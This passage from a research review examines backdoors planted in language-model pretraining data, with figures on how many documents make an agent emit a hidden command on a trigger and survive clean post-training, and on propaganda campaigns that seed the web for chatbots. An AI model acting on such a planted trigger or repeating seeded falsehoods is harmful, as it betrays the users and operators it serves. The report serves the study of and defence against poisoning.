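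A backdoor meant to switch off refusals produced no consistent rise in unsafe answers, although its trigger still changed what the models wrote and often made it incoherent. The researchers suggest that their models, which had trained on only a twentieth of the usual corpus, may not have been capable enough to learn to give coherent harmful answers. If so, more capable models might keep such a backdoor.

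Souly and colleagues never put their 72 models through realistic post-training, so the 250-document experiment left open whether its backdoor would survive in a finished assistant. In Zhang and colleagues' models, the gibberish backdoor clearly survived at 0.001% of the corpus, or one million tokens, but did not clearly survive at a tenth of that dose. The 250 documents contained 420,000 tokens, which is between those two doses, so a backdoor of that size might survive. The comparison is loose because Zhang and colleagues wrote their planted documents as conversations, which is closer to how people use a chatbot.

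The failure of the refusal backdoor seemed to conflict with *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study in which Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned backdoors into models and found that later safety training did not remove them. Zhang and colleagues note that the earlier study inserted its backdoors after pretraining, using a large amount of malicious data. An outsider's web pages would be scattered thinly through a corpus long before safety training began. *Sleeper Agents* is therefore good evidence that safety training can fail to remove a well-learned backdoor, but weak evidence that a few web pages could implant one.

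### A backdoor that reached a finished agent

The October 2026 agent study by Hu and colleagues connects the two lines of work, because the team planted documents only in the pretraining data and then tested the finished agents. Post-training used only clean data and had three stages: fine-tuning on about 144,000 examples, preference training on 9,369 pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks.

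The team tried two triggers. One was a kind of ordinary text that could appear in a user's own request, and the other was a rare string that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The planted documents either stated the rule linking the trigger to the command, in otherwise ordinary prose, or demonstrated the behaviour in sample conversations. The table gives the percentage of test prompts on which the finished agent produced the command in at least one of 32 tries, with planted text at 0.1% of the corpus, or about 500,000 documents.

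| Model (parameters) | Ordinary trigger, stated rule | Ordinary trigger, demonstrations | Rare trigger, stated rule | Rare trigger, demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 0.3% | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 3.2% | 10.5% | 0.0% |

Counting a backdoor as successful if at least one of 32 tries works makes a weak backdoor look strong. If each try worked 5% of the time, independently of the others, at least one of 32 would work 81% of the time. The measure makes sense for an attacker who needs only one success among many users, but it is a poor measure of how the agent usually behaves. In the largest model, the ordinary trigger worked on 50.9% of single tries and the rare one on 1.8%.

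The later stages of post-training barely changed the success rate of the strongest backdoor. It worked on 92.0% of prompts after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Two studies of backdoors implanted during fine-tuning also found that reinforcement learning did not weaken them. In *Kerkoporta* (2026), the success rate went from 94.8% to 96.2% during reinforcement learning on clean tasks. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean fine-tuning cut a backdoor's success rate from 100% to between 40% and 49%, and that reinforcement learning then did not reduce it further.

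The likely reason is that reinforcement learning rewards or penalises what a model does on its practice tasks. If those tasks never contain the trigger, the model never shows the hidden behaviour, so training never penalises it.

Ordinary capability tests didn't reveal the problem either. On standard benchmarks after pretraining, the 4-billion-parameter models trained on data with planted text averaged 58.5%, and the one trained on clean data averaged 58.3%. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend safeguards that don't depend on clean data, such as restricting what an agent may do or checking each command before the computer runs it.

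### Does a constant count hold for complex behaviour?

The 92.7% success rate is for about 500,000 documents. The same study reports 1.4% with 2,500, but that run used the rare trigger, which was much weaker even with about 500,000 documents. With the rare trigger and the same random seed, the success rate in the 4-billion-parameter model was 20.0% with about 500,000 documents, 0.8% with 50,000 and 1.4% with 2,500.

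The 1.4% amounts to 14 prompts out of 1,000, or 0.07% of individual tries. Clean models never produced the command, so the effect is real, but little of the original backdoor remains. The slight advantage of 2,500 documents over 50,000 is probably due to chance.

The study's appendix adds smaller models. This table has all the results for the rare trigger with stated rules.

| Planted documents | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
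|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0% | 0% | not tested |
| 2,500 | 0.1% | not tested | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |
| About 500,000 | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

In the first three rows, each result comes from a single run, and the corpus grows with model size, from 15 billion to 100 billion tokens. The last row averages three runs per model, all trained on 100 billion tokens.

The strangest result is in the middle column, where the 1.7-billion-parameter model did about five times as well with 50,000 documents as it did on average with 500,000. None of the three runs with 500,000 documents exceeded 9.4%. Those documents were also a larger share of the corpus, 0.1% compared with 0.025%, so neither count nor share can explain why the model did worse. The longer training on clean text may have weakened the backdoor, or the single run with 50,000 documents may have been lucky.

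The gap in the data is even wider for the ordinary trigger. All three models scored zero with 250 documents, and so did the two smaller ones with 2,500. The next largest number the team tested was about 500,000, so the number needed for the strong backdoor could be almost anywhere between 2,500 and 500,000, a 200-fold range.

These results don't show whether some number larger than 250 would stay constant as the corpus grows. Every model that received the main dose trained on the same amount of text, so we can't separate the effect of the number of planted documents from the effect of their share of the corpus. Zhang and colleagues had the same problem. A proper test would plant the same 500,000 documents in corpora of several sizes and repeat each run with several seeds.

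For large corpora, it matters whether an attack needs a constant number of documents or a constant share. If the number is constant, the main dose of about 500,000 documents would make up 0.0017% of the Olmo 3 mix. If the share has to stay at 0.1%, the attack would need about 30 million documents. Public comments could not realistically supply even 500,000, because at an inclusion probability of 0.13% that would take about 370 million attempts. If one in seven crawled pages from the attacker's own sites reached the corpus, the attacker would still need about 3.7 million of them in the crawl.

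### Why stated rules may outlast demonstrations

With the ordinary trigger, stated rules had a 92.7% success rate in the largest model, while demonstrations had only 3.2%. Hu and colleagues had reason to expect the opposite, because the demonstrations looked more like the agent conversations in which the trigger would later appear.

They hypothesize that the two kinds of document teach different things. A demonstration teaches the model to give a certain response in a conversation. Clean post-training overwrites that habit with many thousands of conversations in which the model learns to respond differently. A stated rule teaches something more like a fact. Post-training shows the agent how to use its tools but never mentions the rule, so it doesn't correct the rule, and the agent can apply it in a format that none of the planted documents used.

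This fits the evidence that examples opposing a behaviour weaken it far more than unrelated text does. It also resembles synthetic document finetuning, in which models trained on documents about a false claim later used it in unfamiliar tasks. But the experiment did not test the mechanism. The stated rules also appeared in documents with more than twice as many writing styles as the demonstrations, and variety is known to help a model apply what it has learned to new situations. A comparison with equal variety would show how much of the gap remains.

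Documents that state a rule do not always have more lasting effects than sample conversations. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the gibberish backdoor and the brand preferences survived post-training although every planted document was a sample conversation. Graf and colleagues wrote brand passages with and without question-and-answer labels, and the unlabelled ones lost more of their effect in post-training, at least in the larger models. The form of a document may matter most when the model has to turn what it learned into an unfamiliar action.

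### Why model size worked in opposite directions

The agent backdoor grew much stronger as models grew, while the brand preferences that Graf and colleagues planted faded more in larger models after fine-tuning. Part of the difference could come from how the experiments were designed. The largest brand model had 1.3 billion parameters, so the model sizes in the two studies overlap only between 0.6 and 1.3 billion. The brand study also measured small shifts in probability, whereas the agent study looked for one success in 32 tries. But looking for one success in 32 tries can't explain why the agent backdoor strengthened with size, because success on single tries also rose, from 0.7% to 10.9% to 50.9%.

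Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training. That could explain their own result but not why a preference would fade. One possible explanation for both is that larger models learn more from each example, whether it is planted or part of clean post-training. Ordinary conversations include many questions that call for balanced advice, so training on them would weaken a brand preference more in a larger model. Those conversations never contain the trigger, so a larger model would keep what it had learned about the trigger. No experiment has tested this explanation, and Graf and colleagues do not say how many of their fine-tuning examples compared products.

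A third possibility is that a small model learns the stated rule but isn't capable enough to act on it. To do so, the model has to recognize the trigger in a request, connect it with text from pretraining, and write a working command. Preferring one brand's name to another's requires none of these steps, so greater capability would give a larger model no comparable advantage.

Preferences may also fade in fewer cases than it seems. Zhang and colleagues still found a consistent bias after post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. They used 50 pairs of products, while Graf and colleagues used three pairs of companies. They also planted more varied texts than the 40 that Graf and colleagues repeated for each pair. Planting a preference and a backdoor in the same models, with the same post-training, would show whether model size affects the two differently.

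## Documented attempts to influence models by publishing

Governments, protesters and individuals have published text meant to change what chatbots say, and chatbots have repeated some of it. In most cases, the chatbot found the text by searching the web while it answered (retrieval), so these cases are weak evidence about what models learn in training. The best evidence that published text changed a model's weights involves government news articles written for human readers.

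### How to tell training from retrieval

A page's date often shows whether a chatbot retrieved a claim from the web or learned it in training. A chatbot that repeats a page newer than its training cutoff must have retrieved it. When the page is older, either is possible, and the next step is to ask the same question with web search switched off. If the claim disappears, the chatbot probably got it from the web. If it persists over several tries, the model probably learned it in training, though perhaps from other pages that say the same thing.

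Testing an older model, whose training data end before the publication date, helps to rule out those other pages. If the older model gives the same answer without search, the new page is not needed to explain it. If only the newer model gives that answer, the page might be responsible, but the two models also differ in their other training data and post-training.

In a third test, which looks for memorised text, researchers give a base model the opening of an article and check whether it continues word for word. A model that reproduces a long, distinctive passage almost certainly trained on a copy. Failure to reproduce the text proves little, because models seldom memorise text that appears only a few times in their training data. Even a word-for-word match doesn't show that the article changed how the model answers questions.

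A link in a chatbot's answer is good evidence that the chatbot retrieved the linked page, but the answer might have been the same without it. To measure the page's influence, a tester would have to ask the question again with that site blocked. None of the journalists who tested the campaigns below reported doing this.

### Two audits of the Pravda network

The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) reported that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people read them; The Decoder found that one site had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies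 disinformation, warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots, a tactic the group called "LLM grooming".

A month later, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published an audit of ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. NewsGuard asked them about 15 false stories from the network and reported that they repeated the falsehoods in 33% of their answers. The audit did not establish that the articles had entered the chatbots' training data, although Meduza told its readers that they had. Some of the stories were from February 2025, too recent for a model tested for a March report to have learned them in training.

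Common Crawl, the main public web archive, also held few of the network's articles at that time. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by DFRLab, a research group at the US think tank the Atlantic Council, found only 37 Pravda articles there in November 2024. Developers run their own crawlers, so some models may have trained on more. Still, retrieval is the more likely explanation for most of what NewsGuard found.

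Alyukov and colleagues found a much lower figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). On one day in April 2025, they put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, running each chatbot four times in each city. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site. Only four of those 34 used the link to support a false claim. Most described the claims as unverified or disputed, or connected them to known disinformation.

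The choice of questions explains part of the gap between 33% and 5%. Five of the 13 questions came from NewsGuard, and five more matched obscure claims found only in Pravda stories. These ten produced all 34 links. The other three were about well-known falsehoods that major news outlets had debunked. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that chatbots cite Pravda on subjects where a search returns little from reliable sources, known as data voids. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions, for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and for counting answers that repeated a claim while flagging it as disinformation.

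Manipulation through data voids can be deliberate, since a propagandist can look for subjects that nobody else covers, or invent them. NewsGuard's McKenzie Sadeghi makes this point in *AI and Data Voids* (2025), which describes propaganda as exploiting gaps in online information. The two sides therefore disagree less about the mechanism than about how often an ordinary user would encounter it, and neither tested real users' questions.

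Both audits left search on. Alyukov and colleagues used the standard web versions of the chatbots to get the answers ordinary users would see. At least 17 of the 21 false answers they found did not rely on a Pravda link, and about two-thirds of the 21 came from Gemini, although nearly all the Pravda links came from Copilot. Gemini might have learned those falsehoods in training, found them on other sites or made them up. The team thought it unlikely that the falsehoods were made up, because several chatbots gave the same false answers to the same questions, but could not rule it out.

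### Propaganda in the training archives

DFRLab found that Common Crawl held about 40,000 of Pravda's English pages by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. If one in seven survived filtering, the average estimated earlier for English pages, about 5,700 would reach a training corpus. That is within the range of 2,000 to 10,000 documents at which laboratory models began to believe a false claim. However, the laboratory documents all supported one claim, while Pravda's pages cover thousands of stories. Many of the pages are also copies, which developers would remove, and a filter that rejects one page from a site may well reject them all.

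Some developers exclude the Pravda network from their training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a technical report on a model designed to treat languages more equally, describes removing domains sanctioned under EU law, including the network's.

DFRLab could not check whether any model had learned from Pravda. It needed a very large base model that anyone could use, and the training data of the one it chose, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, end in December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed. DFRLab therefore tested the model on older propaganda. The model reproduced, almost word for word, a January 2023 article from the Russian state outlet RT that made false claims about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times during 2023.

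The same test failed for Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian campaign of fake news sites, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 pages from one of the sites. DFRLab takes this as a sign that Meta's filters kept the text out of the training data. That may be right, but the model could also have trained on each page only once or twice and not memorised any of them.

Google attributes a third operation, Glassbridge, to a group of Chinese public relations firms. It failed because the firms' pages load their text with a script that Common Crawl's software doesn't run, so the archive saved the pages without the text. The firms' paid press releases used simpler pages and did reach the model, which could recite one from a Chinese state broadcaster about a documentary on the Iraq War. It could also give the phone numbers and web addresses of small companies named in such releases. Of everything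 DFRLab tested, this comes closest to showing that an ordinary publisher can put a new fact into a large model, though the companies' details may have appeared elsewhere too.

These results show that some propaganda was in the training data. DFRLab also predicts that Pravda's growth "will almost certainly skew future LLM responses". Its tests can't support that prediction, because they measured recitation and never compared the model's opinions with and without the articles.

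### State media in Chinese training data

Waight and colleagues have the strongest evidence that published text has already influenced released models through training. They further pretrained one model on Chinese state media, which made its answers more favourable to the government. That experiment alone can't show a similar effect in commercial models, so they added evidence from real training data and from the commercial models themselves.

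Researchers searched CulturaX, a public training dataset, for passages that matched Chinese state-coordinated media. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese-language part, about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, up to 24% had matches. For a contested subject, the 24% figure probably matters more, because it is closer to the government's share of the discussion.

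Next, the researchers gave commercial models the first half of distinctive phrases from state media. The models completed between 3% and 10% of them correctly, at least as often as they completed phrases from general web text. A model is unlikely to guess such wording, so this is direct evidence that the models were trained on the phrases, if they answered without web access.

The researchers also asked commercial models the same political questions in Chinese and in English. In 75.3% of comparisons, human judges who did not know which answer was which rated the Chinese one as more favourable to China's institutions and leaders. The pattern also held for questions from real users and for questions about Russia and North Korea. Across 37 countries where one language dominates, models' answers were more favourable to the government in the local language than in English where the press was less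 free, with little difference where it was freest.

The comparison between countries is a correlation, as the team acknowledges. Censorship removes criticism as well as adding praise, and private citizens writing in Chinese may have their own reasons to be more favourable to their government. Nobody outside the companies can separate these causes by retraining a commercial model without the state articles. But together, the phrases, the experiment and the answers make training on those articles a likely cause of at least part of the difference.

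Publishing can influence a model even if the publisher didn't plan to. The Chinese state had spent years publishing articles for its own citizens, and other websites reprinted them. A campaign that starts now with a few hundred pages has far less material online.

### Israeli-funded websites written for chatbots

Two contractors for the Israeli government have tried to build such a presence quickly. The first is Clock Tower X, the firm of Brad Parscale, who managed Donald Trump's 2020 campaign. Under a $46.5 million contract, the firm promised websites that would deliver "GPT framing results on GPT conversations". According to the Quincy Institute's *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots How to Talk About Gaza* (2026), Parscale has overseen the publication of hundreds of blog posts since October 2025, on sites that mostly attract a few hundred visitors a month.

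Parscale's team told reporters that popular AI systems were using information from the sites, but the team declined to share data. For *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026), Axios reporters asked ChatGPT about Israel and Hamas in language taken from one of the nine sites, and the answer cited none of them. Scott Stouffer, whose company Market Brew worked on the project, called it a misconception that anyone can persuade AI systems directly and said the aim was to make the information more likely to be retrieved.

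Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (2026) says the news site Drop Site found that several chatbots, particularly Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini, had been "successfully trained" on the sites. It doesn't explain how Drop Site established this, and the companies don't publish their training data. The claim is possible, since a model released in mid-2026 could have trained on pages from late 2025. It would be convincing if a model with search turned off gave a detail found only on those sites, and an earlier model could not. There is firmer evidence that chatbots retrieve such material when they search. YAC News' *DOJ filings show Israel's $46.5m Parscale contract...* (2026) says Perplexity, Copilot and ChatGPT have cited Israeli-funded material.

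The second contractor, the New York media company Piro, runs the Hanover Institute for Public Policy. The institute published 124 reports totaling more than 560,000 words between 6 and 14 August 2026. *The Guardian* found no sign that the institute exists as a legal entity anywhere, according to *124 reports in nine days* (Wullman, 2026). Nearly every headline is a question someone might type into a chatbot, such as whether Israel is committing genocide in Gaza.

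The reports cite UN agencies and human rights groups but frame the evidence in Israel's favour. Twenty note that no court has issued a final verdict on an accusation, and 88 cite the same 2022 study of antisemitic comments on Facebook, 454 times altogether. However, one report contradicts Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu by calling foreign funding of universities a weak explanation for antisemitic incidents. Responsible Statecraft ran 12 of the reports through detection software, which flagged all of them as machine-written.

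Hanover discloses who pays for it in a website notice that names Piro and the Israeli government's advertising agency, and Piro files the reports with the US Justice Department. According to The Jerusalem Post, the institute told readers that it would not call itself independent or neutral. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* (2026) quotes Hanover's two reasons for not naming its researchers: findings should be judged by their sources, and the subject attracts harassment. Piro's co-founder Daniel Rosenberg says the firm is adding accurate, sourced facts to public debate and countering misinformation. He has also advertised the firm's ability to shape how chatbots describe a client. Piro's disclosed work orders total $1 million, but the filings don't show how much of that went to Hanover.

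Calcalist's *Israel is trying to shape what AI chatbots say about Gaza* (2026) reports that *Politico* saw ChatGPT and Perplexity cite Hanover. When *The Jerusalem Post* asked chatbots whether Israel's army was the most moral in the world, Perplexity relied heavily on Hanover, Claude and Gemini did not cite it, and Grok gave no sources. The institute had begun publishing only that month, so the chatbots that cited it must have retrieved its reports. Calcalist also points out that getting cited is different from retraining a model.

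Anika Collier Navaroli argues in Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* (2026) that what a chatbot ingests eventually becomes training data, where its source disappears and nobody can check it. With retrieval, a reader can follow the link. But pages don't automatically become training data, because filters discard most of them. Hanover's output in those nine days comes to about 750,000 tokens, which is more than the gibberish backdoor needed, but it is spread over dozens of contested questions on which millions of other pages exist.

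Hanover Institute's *Do the Rothschilds Control the World's Banks?* (2026) compared ChatGPT's answers to 20 questions about the Rothschild conspiracy theory with the results from Reddit's search. Reddit's results affirmed the theory about seven times as often as they rejected it, while ChatGPT rejected it every time. Reddit is a widely used source of training text, so if ChatGPT simply repeated the majority view there, it would have affirmed the theory. Better sources and post-training presumably outweighed the posts.

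More such sites may be on the way. Thakker (2026), in *Israel Is Funding AI Chatbot Propaganda*, reported another in September.

### Protesters and a false report of the president's death

Protesters want to make models less useful, and many regard this as resistance to companies that train on creative work without permission. A Reddit community devoted to the idea began in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026).

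Its best-known success was a set of coordinated posts falsely claiming that President Trump had died of rabies on 7 June 2026, after a bite from Vice President JD Vance. For a time, people who asked the search engine DuckDuckGo got an AI summary that said Trump was dead. By far the simplest explanation is that the search engine retrieved the posts, since search summaries are built from the pages it finds, and this one had apparently been corrected by mid-August. AdNews, however, describes the model as having absorbed the posts. The error is striking because there are many reliable sources on whether the president is alive.

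Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that such attacks are fairly effective and need little published material. He added that brands do much the same when they try to get chatbots to recommend them. Reddit has left the community alone because it considers the posts obvious satire. The company says its systems now block 23 million views of spam a day.

Damaging a model's general quality is much harder than getting a false claim into a search summary, because the damage depends on the corrupted share of the training text. To supply even 0.1% of a corpus the size of the Olmo 3 mix, each of the 46,000 followers would have to contribute nearly 100,000 words that pass the filters. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* (2026) warns that the movement could also harm ordinary users, who are the most likely to see a false answer.

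In the Polish essay *AI poisoning*, Wilkowski (2026) doubts that these attempts work as protest. Supporters compare them to civil disobedience, including Rosa Parks's refusal to give up her bus seat, and say that generative AI threatens nearly 2.5 million creative jobs in Britain. Wilkowski replies that most attacks affect one system or one user until the company updates its defences. Resizing an image can also defeat the tools that artists use to protect their pictures. An effective protest would have to make AI useless for important tasks everywhere, and no attack so far has come close to doing that.

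### Single pages by lone writers

One person can change a chatbot's answer within a day if nobody else has written about the subject. In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published an article on his personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself first. He had invented everything in it, including a hot-dog-eating championship. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's AI tools repeated the ranking, but Claude did not. The tools had retrieved the article rather than learned it in training, because no developer trains and releases a model that fast.

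Wilkowski gives a similar example from the same month, when Google's AI summaries were still describing a cat called Sir Mewlington Von Pissbreath who wore a top hat and spoke Cantonese. Both subjects were complete data voids, with no other sources available. The examples show how readily a chatbot accepts the only source it can find, but not how it would treat a single page on a subject that many other pages cover.

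### The argument over writing for future models

Some writers hope for a more lasting influence and urge others to write with future models in mind. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen argued in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that writing is one of the few ways an ordinary person can affect what AI systems become, because models have to learn to predict the text. On this view, people who publish nothing leave that influence to those who do. The economist Tyler Cowen says he wrote one of his books mainly for AI readers, which he expects to become a large and attentive part of any serious author's audience.

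In a 2025 essay, *Writing for the AIs*, the blogger Scott Alexander was mostly sceptical about writing to influence models. He distinguished three hopes: to teach models what the writer knows, to persuade them of the writer's beliefs, and to leave enough text for a model to imitate the writer. He doubted that persuasion would work, because a model that absorbs whatever is most common will give one good essay little weight against millions of careless comments, while a model clever enough to judge arguments for itself may not need the essay.

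The experiments partly support both sides. Training on documents can change a model's beliefs and even its conduct, as Branwen assumes. But models usually needed tens of exposures to learn even obscure facts, and contested claims probably take far more, which supports Alexander's doubt about single essays. The hope of passing on knowledge has the most support, because an undisputed fact doesn't have to outweigh competing claims. Llama's recall of small companies' phone numbers suggests that a large model can learn such facts. No one has tested whether an essay published once, on one site, would have the same effect.

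### Which cases involved trained weights

Judged by dates, links and memorised text, the cases divide as follows.

| Case | Amount published | What changed | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese state media | At least 3.1 million matching documents in one dataset | Models complete its phrases and give more favourable answers in Chinese | Training for the phrases, and probably for part of the difference in answers |
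| RT article on biological laboratories | 1 article, archived at least 17 times | A base model recites it | Training, but nobody has tested its effect on other answers |
| Pravda network | 3.6 million articles in 2024 | False claims in 5% or 33% of answers, depending on the audit | Retrieval where the chatbot gave a link, otherwise unknown |
| Parscale's websites | Hundreds of posts on nine sites | Some chatbots cite them | Retrieval, with a claim of training that lacks published proof |
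| Hanover Institute | 124 reports in nine days | ChatGPT and Perplexity cite them | Retrieval |
| False report of Trump's death | A set of coordinated posts | One search engine's summary repeated it | Retrieval |
| Germain's hot dog ranking | 1 page | ChatGPT and Google's tools repeated it | Retrieval |

Among these cases, the findings about Pravda are the most likely to change. Its pages entered Common Crawl in large numbers only during 2025, so models trained on newer crawls may be the first to have learned from them. Researchers could test this by asking such a model and an older one from the same developer about stories that only Pravda published. Both models would need to have search turned off.
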